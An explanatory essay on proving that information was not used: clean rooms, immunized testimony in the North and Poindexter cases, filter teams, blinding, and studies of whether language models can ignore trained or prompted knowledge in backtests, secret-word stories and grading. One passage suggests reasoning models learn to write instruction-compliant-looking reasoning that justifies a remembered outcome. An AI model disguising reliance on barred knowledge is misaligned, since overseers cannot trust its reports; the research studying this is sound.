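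In 1992, a federal appeals court upheld an order against Atari, but said that reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by examining it) could be lawful if it was "untainted by the purloined copy". Atari's program included instructions that the console did not need, which suggested copying. Atari had no formal clean room, and it had mixed legitimate research with material it had no right to use, which a clean room is meant to prevent. *Comparison of Atari and Sega as to Copyright Infringement by Reverse Engineering* contrasts this with Sega's case against the game maker Accolade, which had disassembled Sega's program (translated it back into readable instructions) and won its appeal.

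The law does not generally require a clean room. The trial judge in the Sega case criticized Accolade for not using one, as Microprocessor Report noted, but the appeals court decided that disassembling the program was fair use. The Sedona Conference says that trade secret law doesn't normally require one either, though a court may let an expert witness criticize a company for not using one. A clean room is evidence of independent work, but it isn't always enough. In a 2014 case, signs of contamination outweighed the fact that a company had hired outside firms to redesign its chips.

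How much a clean room has to exclude depends on the law. A copyright owner must show that the new program is substantially similar to the old one, so exposure alone is not infringement. Trade secret law is closer to the non-use standard. In 2021, a federal appeals court treated relying on a secret to assist or accelerate research as use. Such use can leave the final product with no resemblance to the secret.

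### Proving that testimony was not used

American law addresses non-use most directly when the government forces people to testify. The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give evidence against themselves, but the government can override a refusal by granting immunity. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), witnesses argued that they should not have to testify unless the government promised never to prosecute them for the crimes they described. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government only had to promise not to use their testimony, or anything derived from it, against them.

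In *Kastigar v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that this protection leaves the witness and the prosecutors in "substantially the same position" as if the witness had stayed silent. This is a legal version of the non-use standard. The witnesses had objected that nobody could detect subtle uses of their testimony. The Court answered that the prosecution must prove all its evidence comes from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony", so a defendant does not have to rely on the prosecutors' good faith. Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that courts are too fallible at establishing facts for this to work, and that only a promise not to prosecute would be reliable.

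The prosecution of Oliver North, a former White House national security aide, was a severe test of the rule. In July 1987, North testified to Congress for six days, under immunity and on live television, about secret arms sales to Iran and payments to rebels in Nicaragua. Before he testified, prosecutors identified their witnesses and sealed copies of their evidence. They also avoided his testimony, kept a file of accidental exposures to it, and told witnesses not to repeat anything they had learned from it. A jury later convicted him of three crimes.

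The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990) nevertheless set aside the convictions, because the trial judge had checked how the prosecutors found their witnesses but not whether North's testimony had changed what those witnesses said. Some officials had studied the testimony closely. A CIA lawyer who helped colleagues prepare to testify had videotaped most of it and annotated the transcripts. Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser, had already testified to Congress but asked to return after hearing North, then revised his account and apparently recalled things he had not recalled before.

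The trial judge had reasoned that it did not matter if North's testimony refreshed a witness's memory, as long as the witness told the truth. The appeals court replied that the law prohibits the use of immunized testimony, whether or not the resulting evidence is true. It imagined a witness who has completely forgotten an event, then remembers it after hearing the defendant's immunized testimony. The witness's evidence may be accurate, but the prosecution would not have had it without that testimony.

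Telling witnesses not to use what they had heard was not enough either. The court agreed with North that witnesses could not check every answer by asking themselves whether they had known it before hearing North's testimony. A judge also could not detect the testimony's influence by reading the transcripts, because a witness might include details from it without saying where they came from.

To keep a witness's evidence, the prosecution would have to show either that the witness had never encountered North's testimony or that prosecutors had recorded all of the evidence beforehand ("canned" it, in the court's term). If necessary, the trial judge would have to check the evidence line by line. The prosecution only had to show that North's testimony had more likely than not gone unused, but it had to show this for every item, unless it could prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a failure to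 do so was harmless.

In a second opinion that November, the D.C. Circuit said prosecutors could use other methods of proof. It accepted that a witness who had seen only a newspaper headline might be unaffected. But if witnesses could not tell how much the testimony had influenced them, their uncertainty would count against the prosecution. Chief Judge Patricia Wald dissented, partly because prosecutors can't control what witnesses watch, and a hostile witness might deliberately watch immunized testimony to ruin a case. The majority answered that prosecutors should record those witnesses' evidence before the immunized testimony was given. The case against North ended in 1991, after McFarlane said that North's testimony had colored his own.

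Asking witnesses whether they were influenced was also a problem in the trial of John Poindexter, North's former superior, who like North had testified to Congress under immunity. North told the judge that he could not separate his own memories from Poindexter's testimony. The judge thought North was lying to help a former colleague and let him testify. But the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. M Poindexter* reversed all five convictions, because the prosecution had not shown that it made no use of Poindexter's testimony. It is much easier to prove this if the witness never had the information. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. William J. Kilroy* (1994), the trial judge had found no taint because the indictment depended on one witness, who knew nothing of the protected material when he testified.

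Courts disagree about whether immunized testimony may influence a prosecutor's decisions, such as which witness to call, without becoming evidence. In a 1973 case, a prosecutor had read three volumes of immunized testimony without knowing that it was immunized. An appeals court prohibited every kind of use, reasoning that he could not have erased the testimony from his mind. Other courts have tolerated some influence on a prosecutor's thinking because they worry that a complete ban would give defendants full immunity whenever a prosecutor had seen their testimony. The judges in North's case didn't have to decide the question, because his prosecutors had avoided significant exposure to his testimony.

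### Filter teams

Investigators often seize computers that contain both evidence and private messages between a suspect and a lawyer. A filter team, also called a taint team, consists of government lawyers and agents who are not working on the case. They examine the material first, remove what the law protects, and pass on the rest. A filter team can also keep prosecutors from seeing compelled statements.

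A filter team resembles a clean room, except that it works for the same government that wants the evidence. In 2006, a federal appeals court refused to let the government use a filter team to review subpoenaed documents before the people claiming privilege could review them. The court worried that the team might take a narrow view of what was privileged or make mistakes. In the case against Manuel Noriega, Panama's former ruler, a filter team had given investigators recordings of his conversations with his lawyers.

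Prosecutors may also ignore the barrier. After guards from the security company Blackwater shot civilians in Baghdad in 2007, they had to give statements to State Department investigators. The Justice Department assigned senior lawyers to help the trial team avoid those statements, but the team ignored their warnings. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard 25 witnesses over three weeks on whether the government had used the statements. The judge dismissed the charges in 2009, finding that the statements had tainted much of the evidence, including Iraqi witnesses' testimony and a guard's journal. The D.C. Circuit (2011) sent the case back for a more precise review because the judge had rejected whole pieces of evidence when perhaps only parts were tainted.

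### When one person has to do both jobs

Walls are less useful when a company hires someone to make decisions that a former employer's secrets could help with. In 1994, William Redmond left a senior job at PepsiCo for one at Quaker, which sold competing drinks. He knew PepsiCo's prices and plans for the coming year. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept him out of the new job for several months. The court thought he would inevitably rely on PepsiCo's secrets unless he had "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information". It also doubted he would try to avoid using them, because he had not been honest with PepsiCo about his plans to leave.

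This reasoning is called the inevitable disclosure doctrine, though it mainly concerns use. Critics object that it can prevent people from changing jobs even if they never agreed not to work for a competitor and have done nothing wrong. A California appeals court rejected the doctrine for this reason in 2002. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 does not let courts restrict a person's employment merely because of what they know. Under that law, the former employer must provide evidence of a threat, whereas immunity law makes the prosecution prove that it did not use the testimony. The burdens differ because a strict rule against use in trade secret cases would put an employee out of a job.

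### Blinding

Scientists withhold information from people whose judgment it could affect, even people they trust. In a blinded drug trial, the people who assess the patients do not know who received the drug. In 2012, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed 21 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the results. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by an average of 36%.

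Information that forensic examiners are told to ignore can also sway them. In a 2006 study, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron showed five fingerprint experts pairs of prints that the experts themselves had judged to be matches years earlier. The researchers said the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had made a false match, but told the experts to ignore this and consider only the prints. Three experts now said the prints did not match, and one could not decide. Five people are too few to estimate how common such errors are, but the result shows that experience and an instruction do not always protect an expert's judgment.

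An examiner eventually has to see a suspect's prints to compare them, so blinding can't be complete. Some laboratories instead have examiners record the details they see in the crime scene print before looking at the suspect's. As with canned testimony, the earlier record makes it possible to see what changed after they saw the suspect's prints.

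## Can a model answer as if it had never learned something in training?

Nobody can block a model's access to information in its weights, so people who want a model to work without that information usually rely on a prompted cutoff. Many of them are researchers who use historical data to test forecasts and trading strategies, a method called backtesting. They fit a statistical model to data up to some past date, have it predict the following year, compare the prediction with what happened, then move the date forward and repeat. The test is fair because the statistical model is fitted only to data from before the forecast period.

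A language model's training text usually covers the whole period it is asked to predict. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that this text can include both a news item, such as a government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and later articles about the sharp rise in share price that followed. A model that "predicts" the rise may simply be recalling it, a problem economists call lookahead bias. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models trained on text up to different years. Those whose training text covered the outcome period seemed significantly better at predicting share returns.

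The safe alternative is to ask only about events after the model's training. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this by collecting forecasts before governments release the figures. But this is slow, and Li and colleagues point out that the most capable models tend to have the latest training cutoffs, which leaves the fewest events to test them on. Comparing several models is harder still, because the events must come after all of their cutoffs. If an instruction could make a model answer as if it didn't know about past events, researchers could use decades of data with almost no extra effort.

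### Facts, word meanings and causes

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* tested prompts that told models their memory ended on a certain date and that they must assume they had never learned anything later, even if it seemed obvious. It used three sets of questions. The first had 675 questions about facts that an event had changed, such as who the US president is. The second asked for definitions of 303 words that were new or had gained new meanings, such as "TikTok" with a cutoff before the app existed. The third had 689 questions like the one about the Tokyo Olympics, which don't ask about the event after the cutoff but about something it caused.

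On average, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o succeeded on about 82.5% of the direct facts, 70% of the word meanings and 19.2% of the causal questions. One causal question asks, from the standpoint of 2015, whether EU citizens will still be able to work freely in the UK in 2021. Someone in 2015 would probably have said yes, because the Brexit referendum was a year away. The question doesn't mention the referendum, so a model has to notice that its usual answer depends on an event it was told not to use.

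Even the high scores don't show that models behaved as if they were ignorant. A model can name the president in 2022 by recalling a dated fact, as a historian would. For facts and causes, a model succeeded if the prompt changed its answer. For word meanings, it succeeded if its definition moved even slightly closer to the older sense. A model could therefore pass by using the forbidden fact to work out which answer to avoid.

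*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* tests models on 900 wars, battles and other events since the thirteenth century. For each event, it sets a cutoff in the same year or up to nine years earlier and asks whether an event of that name has ever occurred. The correct answer is always no. A system that had never heard of a battle couldn't tell whether it happened after the cutoff or was an obscure earlier one. The test therefore rewards a model for remembering the year, which it is supposed not to know, and using it to answer. This measures how well a model can act ignorant, which is useful for historical fiction but of little help to a forecasting researcher.

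### Dates nobody could have predicted

In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked models for the exact dates of about 300 disasters, election results and other events that nobody could have dated in advance, so a correct date under a cutoff almost certainly came from memory. They set the cutoff a week, a month or a year before each event, and counted only events that the model could date correctly without one.

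GPT-4o was explicitly told not to use information from after a cutoff date, but it still gave the correct date for 38% of events when the cutoff was a week before the event, 9.5% when it was a month before and 3.5% when it was a year before. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the correct date 97.7%, 94.4% and 71.7% of the time at the same intervals. Liu and colleagues suggest that determining whether an event falls before or after the cutoff is hard for models when the two dates are close.

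They also found that models leaked more where they remembered more. But memory can't fully explain the difference in leakage between Claude and Gemini, because they could date almost the same share of events without a cutoff (86.5% and 86.9%). Gemini was also able to comply more often than it first did. Its leakage with a one-week gap fell to 20% when a follow-up question had it check its answer for later knowledge and try again.

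Ding and colleagues ran an extended version of this test on models from early 2026. The table shows how often each model gave the barred date.

| Model | Cutoff 1 day before | 14 days before | 30 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% |

Gemini's rate is well below its predecessor's, though the two studies worded their prompts differently. All three models still gave the date nearly half the time when the cutoff was the day before. When they wrote short lists of facts about a topic, 13–17% of their claims depended on later information.

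These questions test whether a model discloses what it knows more than whether it uses that knowledge. One sets a cutoff of June 10, 2018, and asks when rescuers brought twelve boys and their football coach out of a flooded cave in Thailand. The boys had not yet entered the cave on that date, so the question reveals that something will happen to them. The prompt lets the model answer that it doesn't know, so a model that remembers the rescue date can pass by giving that answer.

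Liu and colleagues also asked for the share prices of seven large technology companies a year after the cutoff, and counted a prediction as a leak if it came within about 3% of the real price. An explicit instruction cut GPT-4o's leakage from 86.6% to 7.2%, but it also increased the average gap between GPT-4o's predictions and those of human analysts from $72 to $491, more than most of the shares cost. A few extreme predictions could account for much of this average. Still, GPT-4o seems to have overcorrected, avoiding the true price partly by giving implausible ones. Gemini's leakage fell from 36.2% to 5.9% while its average gap from the analysts rose only from $78 to $85, so avoiding the true price didn't require implausible answers.

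The instruction did not help on another task, listing notable computer science papers published before a given date. Leakage rose from 82% to 86% for GPT-4o and from 66% to 81% for Claude. Liu and colleagues suspect that models learn what a paper says much better than when it was published.

### What happens to forecasts

Li and colleagues measured leakage through the accuracy of forecasts, so a model could leak without stating anything it shouldn't. They averaged the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, over many questions. Suppose an event really has probability *q* and the forecaster says *p*. The expected score is

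$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters get the best expected score by saying what they believe. The second term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. If an event has a 40% chance, even someone who correctly says 40% will average 0.24, while always saying 50% gives 0.25. A very low score on questions that were uncertain at the time therefore suggests that the forecaster knew some of the outcomes.

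Li and colleagues gave nine models yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website. About 200 questions had resolved before the earliest training cutoff among the models (April 2024), so all the models had probably seen the answers. About 276 were meant to have resolved after the latest cutoff (January 2025), so no model should have seen those answers. The models answered each question three times, with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, and with and without a request to reason first. If the instruction made the models answer as if they had never seen the outcomes, they should have scored about the same on both sets.

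Models scored much better on the earlier questions, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions, leaving a difference of 0.010 in Brier score, but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, leaving 0.111. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events such as elections is harder to suppress because it is more deeply embedded in what models learn.

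Some of the leakage was obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted with certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the application. Other cases were ambiguous. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine within a year at roughly 10–20%, based on earlier wars, then forecast 4%. Knowledge that no ceasefire came may have influenced the forecast, but a forecaster in January 2023 could easily have said 4% too.

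The gap was larger for the three models trained to reason than for the other six. Asking for written reasoning widened it slightly in both groups, from 0.086 to 0.097 for the reasoning models and from 0.064 to 0.067 for the others. The reasoning models' traces were also marginally cleaner. Li and colleagues think that training rewards these models both for correct answers and for reasoning that appears to follow instructions, which teaches them to justify a remembered outcome, but they didn't test this. The reasoning models may also just remember more.

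### Is the gap really leakage?

The two sets contain different questions, so the later ones could have been harder. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) argues that in backtests generally, later periods also have different market conditions, so a drop in performance after the training cutoff can't by itself show that a model had memorized the earlier outcomes.

The instruction in Li and colleagues' experiment creates a further problem because it set the same cutoff, January 2023, for both sets of questions. A model that complied perfectly would forecast up to about fifteen months ahead on the earlier questions and at least two years ahead on the later ones. It would probably do worse on the later ones, so some gap in performance should remain even without leakage.

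Human forecasters found the two sets almost equally difficult, but that doesn't remove this problem, because they made their predictions soon after each question opened. Their difference of 0.011 also matters more than it first appears to, because it is between an eighth and a sixth of the gaps reported for the models under the instruction (0.086 and 0.064). Li and colleagues compare it instead with the models' average gap of 0.13. The paper's opening diagram gives scores of 0.11 without the instruction, 0.13 with it and 0.26 for true ignorance, which would mean that the instruction closed only about 13% of the gap.

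The comparison between DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 avoids both problems because both models answered the same late-2024 questions under the same instruction, and only DeepSeek's training covered that period. The comparison includes only one pair of models and three months of questions, and the paper gives DeepSeek's training cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. But if DeepSeek hadn't seen some of the outcomes, that would reduce the measured leakage.

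The timing of the drop in accuracy is also good evidence. GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 at September 2024 and DeepSeek's by about 0.17 at January 2025, which is when each model's training data ended. Harder questions would have affected both models at the same time.

At least one question, whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by January 1, 2025, was in the wrong set. The paper treats its outcome as unknown to every model, yet Gemini's reasoning cited a report from November 25, 2024, two days before the ceasefire began. Mistakes like this would hide leakage by giving models an advantage on the later questions. The experiment provides strong evidence that the models leaked, but much weaker evidence of how much.

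Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, found a way to avoid using two sets of questions. They gave models the US interest rate, growth and inflation for a real date and asked for a forecast one year ahead. Then they gave the same figures with a false date in 2030. For example:

1. The model must use no knowledge from after May 15, 2002, apart from the statistics in the prompt.
2. It reads that today is May 15, 2005, the Federal Reserve's interest rate is 3.0%, growth is 3.6% and inflation is 3.5%. It forecasts the interest rate a year later.
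3. In a separate run, it gets the same instruction and figures, but today is February 15, 2030.

A model that knows nothing after 2002 has no basis for forecasting differently for 2005 and 2030. Testing for such differences comes close to the non-use standard because it compares whole distributions of answers. Eliseev and Seleznev used 80 real dates between 2005 and 2025 and collected 100 forecasts for each version of the prompt. None of the three models they tested (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) passed.

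In one forecast, Kimi correctly predicted an interest rate of 5.0% for May 2006, based on how the Federal Reserve had raised rates in 1994 and 1999. The reasoning is sensible and mentions nothing after 2002, so this answer alone doesn't show whether Kimi used skill or memory. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, argue that the same is true of any forecast about a period that a model's training covered. In their tests, models told to respect a historical cutoff remained as accurate as if they were recalling the figures.

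The fake date test also has weaknesses. A model might treat 2030 differently for reasons unrelated to leakage, perhaps because science fiction mentions some years more than others. To check, Eliseev and Seleznev set the cutoff near the models' release and varied the date up to 2035. The forecasts changed a little, but mostly much less than between real and fake dates. A model might also treat "today" as the real cutoff and use knowledge up to 2005. A second version of the test removes that ambiguity by making the two dates the same, and the models failed it too. But in that version, the forecasts could also differ because the model knows more about the economy around the real date, and it is allowed to use that knowledge. Passing either test would not prove much, because a model could leak equally with real and fake dates.

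### How the wording matters

Ding and colleagues compared instructions that they treated as equivalent. "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" consistently led to less leakage than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and putting the cutoff before the question worked better than putting it after. They conclude that models respond to surface cues and don't check each fact against the date, so they then trained models to make that check. The effect of position is better evidence for this conclusion than the effect of phrasing. Moving a sentence doesn't change its meaning, but the two phrasings differ in meaning because only the first forbids using later information.

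Showing a model examples of good answers can reduce leakage or increase it. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, examples cut leakage on dates from 76.8% to 21.8%, but raised it from 21.8% to 26.8% when the model wrote lists of facts. After seeing examples, one model described the actress Emma Watson as of January 2011 and noted that she had not yet become a UN Women Goodwill Ambassador. This was true, but nobody in 2011 would have thought to write it, because she was appointed in 2014.

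*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* tested two short additions to the prompt. Self-Recall has the model write one sentence stating its cutoff before it answers. Question-Recall has it write one sentence about relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their dates. The table shows how often models chose the correct answer to causal questions.

| Addition to the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | gpt-oss-120b |
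|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 39.0% | 61.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 25.1% | 32.6% | 61.2% |
| Self-Recall | 64.6% | 53.2% | 68.4% |
| Question-Recall | 55.1% | 43.6% | 68.9% |
| Self-Recall, then Question-Recall | 66.4% | 58.6% | 70.2% |

Adding one sentence made a considerable difference, which suggests that models could have avoided many of the original failures. But a model that states the cutoff doesn't always follow it. When asked to define "flash mob" with a cutoff before 2003, a model wrote that its knowledge was limited to that period, then gave the modern definition, including the role of social media. Self-Recall raised GPT-4o's score on word meanings only from 66.8% to 68.5%.

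Some of the successes are questionable too. One question was when YouTube's Partner Program launched, with a cutoff at the end of 2004. With Question-Recall, the model wrote that no notable events about the program's launch had occurred before 2005 and chose "Never launched", which counted as a pass. But YouTube did not exist until 2005, so a system with no later knowledge would not have recognized the name.

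In another example, a model gave a correct answer while revealing knowledge it was supposed to ignore. It was told to answer as if its knowledge stopped at the end of 2020, then asked whether Bitcoin was legal tender in El Salvador. It wrote that the country's legislature had passed the Bitcoin law on June 9, 2021, added that it had no information about events after 2020, and answered no, which the test counts as correct.

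Scores also depend heavily on how researchers build the test. With the same basic prompt, GPT-4o switched away from the true outcome on 14.4% of the causal questions in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* and on 56.7% in the later study. The later study removed questions that any of its models got wrong without a cutoff. In the earlier one, a model that already gave the outdated answer without a cutoff could not succeed, because it had nothing to change. The earlier study also describes offering two answers, while the later one offered four, which gives a model more ways to avoid the true one. Neither percentage measures how often GPT-4o complies in general.

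### Does reasoning help?

The studies seem to contradict each other on whether reasoning makes models better at ignoring what they learned.

| Study | Comparison | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* | DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason, against DeepSeek-V3 | Causal questions | Success 72% against 15% |
| *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* | GPT-4o with and without "step by step" | Causal questions | Correct answers fell from 50.5% to 25.1% |
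| *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* | Llama-3.3-70B with and without "step by step" | Whether historical events had occurred | Success rose from 72.0% to 82.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without "step by step" | Dates of events a week later | Leakage rose from 60.3% to 68.7% |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B with and without "step by step" | Dates of events | Leakage fell from 76.8% to 56.0% |
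| Li and colleagues | Three reasoning models against six others | Forecasts | Gap of 0.086 against 0.064 |

Part of the explanation is that "reasoning" can mean either answering step by step when prompted or working through problems as a result of training. Adding "Let's think step by step" makes an ordinary model write out whatever seems relevant, which may include the barred fact. On the YouTube question, GPT-4o or one of the other models wrote that the program had launched in 2007 and then chose 2007. DeepSeek-R1 had extensive training in working through problems and revising its approach before answering. Its developers built it from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, so the two had learned much the same facts. The difference in their scores is therefore probably due to that training. The step-by-step prompt also made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b, which already reasons before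 it answers.

Whether writing down the year helps also depends on the task. When the question is whether a battle had happened, it makes the answer easy, because the model only has to compare the year with the cutoff. Writing down the year of YouTube's program did not help, because the model then had to imagine a world in which it didn't know that year.

The forecasting study also used a different kind of measure. Li and colleagues measured how much knowing the outcome influenced a probability, while the other studies in the table mostly checked whether a model gave the barred answer. A reasoning model could be better at recognizing which answer to avoid, yet its confidence could still be affected by the outcome. That would explain why reasoning models did so well on causal questions and so badly on forecasts, but nobody has shown it by giving the same models both tests under the same conditions.

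### Answering only from a document

People often tell a model to answer only from a document, such as a contract or a patient's file. The instruction rules out most of what the model learned about the subject, but not all its training, because the model needs some of that to understand the words. A model that complies would answer like a reader who has ordinary background knowledge but doesn't know the fact in question. What counts as ordinary background is a matter of judgment.

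The clearest test is to give a model a document that contradicts its training. If the document gives 2022 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, a model that answers 2022 has followed the document, and one that answers 2021 has used its training. But the second model may have treated the date as a mistake its user would want to know about. A test of compliance therefore has to instruct the model to answer from the document even if the document is wrong.

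Researchers can also leave the answer out of the document. *Thomson* (2026), which concerns models for legal and other professional work, uses a benchmark called FaithEval. In 2,400 of its questions, the document is relevant but lacks a necessary detail, so the model should answer "unknown". One question is whether more people drove to work alone or shared a car in 2009. The document gives the number who drove alone that year, but gives the number who shared a car only for 2015. A model, like most people, could guess that more drove alone, but the document doesn't establish it. In another 1,500 questions, the documents contradict each other, and the model has to report the conflict instead of choosing a side.

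*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with two documents, one containing the key information and one without it. The model has to answer from the first and decline with the second, so it can't do well by refusing every question. If it gives the correct answer without the key information, it may have used its training. A wrong answer suggests that it made something up.

When a document contains the answer and the model's training agrees with it, the output still doesn't reveal which source the model used. Training could also affect how a model reads an unclear passage. If a contract uses a common phrase in an unusual way, a model, like a lawyer, may give the phrase its usual meaning without detecting that it relied on anything beyond the text.

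Researchers sometimes remove names and dates from a document so that a model can't connect it with anything it remembers. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that this fails too, because models can work out the companies and dates from the remaining text.

### Playing someone who knows less

A model may also have to play someone who knows less than it does, such as a student for trainee teachers to practice on or a commander in a historical battle. Liu and colleagues mention BattleAgent, a program that simulates historical battles, and warn that its Second World War soldiers could act on knowledge from after 1945. Eliseev and Seleznev raise a similar concern about economists who use models in place of survey respondents. If a simulated household from 2021 gives answers that reflect what happened to inflation in 2022, those answers don't show what real households expected.

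Ding and colleagues found that telling a model "Assume today is May 1, 2009" led to more leakage than directly forbidding later information. This is some evidence about role-play, because the first phrasing asks the model to take on the viewpoint of someone living then. When writing such a role, it therefore probably helps to state what the character doesn't know as well as who the character is. Presentation also mattered a great deal for Zhang's game characters, though the information they had to ignore was in the context rather than learned in training.

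Playing a weaker student is harder than playing someone from the past, because a student's ignorance shows in particular mistakes. A child who hasn't understood fractions may add the tops and the bottoms, and say that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. A model that knows the answer is 5/6 can avoid it by giving any other number, but few children would answer 7/9. A test that only counted wrong answers would score 7/9 the same as 2/5. Under the non-use standard, the model has to make the same errors as real students, about as often, and also get the easier questions right. Researchers can check this against records of students' answers, a comparison that forecasting researchers lack.

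## Can a model disregard information in its prompt?

Leakage is easier to measure when the forbidden information is in the prompt, because researchers can delete it and run the same model again. The results depend heavily on what the model has to produce.

### Secret words in stories

In Holtzman and West's secret-word experiment, a reader model matched a word to one of two stories. The experiment covered seven models and fifteen words, including "umbrella", "justice" and "invoice", and the same model served as writer and reader. The table shows how often the reader picked the right story when the writer was told not to hint at the word (the milder instruction) and when it was told to avoid anything associated with the word (the stronger one). Guessing would give 50%.

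| Model | Instruction not to hint | Instruction to avoid all associations | Same, with a reader looking for avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 48.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 34.3% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 42.9% |

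The second column is mostly below 50% because the writers overcorrect. If one writer is avoiding "patience" and the other "copper", the first story will probably have less to do with patience than the second, so a reader looking for patience picks the wrong one. Reversing the reader's choice takes advantage of this, but it only works for someone who has a particular word to test. When Holtzman and West told the reader to look for topics the writer seemed to have avoided, the reader did better than chance only with Opus and Grok.

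A model can also reveal a secret by breaking a habit to avoid it. Under the stronger instruction, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those for "violin" and "entropy". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room instead. Anyone who had read several of its stories could have guessed that secret from the missing lighthouse.

To see how much the milder instruction helped, Holtzman and West also told models "Your word is 'X'" without asking them to hide it. Readers then picked the right story 97–100% of the time for four models. The instruction not to hint lowered this rate by 20–27 percentage points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, and from 99% to 42% for GPT-5.4, but made no difference for Opus. This comparison may overstate the instruction's effect, because a model that is given a word and then asked for a story could reasonably take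 the word as its theme.

The type of writing mattered more. Short jokes leaked nothing measurable, because models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was. For eleven of the fifteen secret words, Opus told a joke about atoms that "make up everything", and for the other four it told the same joke as when it had no secret. Jokes with several paragraphs of setup did leak, at 72% for Sonnet and 70% for DeepSeek. In five-paragraph essays on a topic of the model's choice, only Llama leaked clearly (71%), apparently through the topics it picked. When the secret was "violin", for example, it wrote about live music. Opus's figure fell from 78% in stories to 53% in essays, which were almost as long but more rigidly structured.

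Small models didn't leak measurably either. Readers did no better than chance with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), but reached 84% accuracy with the 70-billion version. Small models aren't necessarily better at keeping secrets, though. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models pay closer attention to the prompt and write more varied text, which gives the secret more chances to affect a choice.

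Another approach was to give the model a decoy, a second word to focus on instead of the secret. With Llama, the reader's accuracy on the real secret fell to 51%, while the decoy leaked at 71%. Accuracy fell by 16–19 points for DeepSeek and Opus but did not fall for Sonnet. A decoy may be enough for someone who only wants to protect the secret, though the story then contains traces of a subject nobody asked for.

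These results rest on only fifteen stories per model for each instruction. Each of the 420 trials per model reuses two of those stories, so the trials are not independent, and a few unusual stories could shift a score considerably. The effect persisted with other words, but it was weaker for fifteen randomly chosen common nouns (60–70% for the four models that leaked most). Most confidential information is also unlike a single word in an almost empty prompt. Holtzman and West give the example of a financial assistant that must not mention its company's lack of capital but might refer to "running out of money" in a report on another subject. They did not test such cases, and a longer prompt might weaken the influence of any one fact.

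### Earlier scores

In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 said 25%, and those who saw 65 said 45%. This pull toward a recently seen number is called anchoring.

Companies use models to grade other models' work. When a rejected text comes back after revision, its earlier score may still be in the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade twenty texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. Another also called the text a revision, though it was unchanged, and gave an attempt number and an earlier score drawn at random from below 4.

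Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when the prompt included this history. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, which reduced the share of texts that passed by 22 and 14 percentage points respectively. Llama-3.3-70B's scores fell by only 0.03, and Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear effect. The models weren't disobeying anything, because they couldn't know that the earlier score was random, and a genuine score would have been evidence about the text.

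Kapetanovic and colleagues then added a warning to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision details, saying these "MUST NOT influence your judgment". They tested the warning together with an instruction to analyze each criterion step by step, using GPT-4.1 on a single summary.

| Added instruction | Score without the history | Score with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
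| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |

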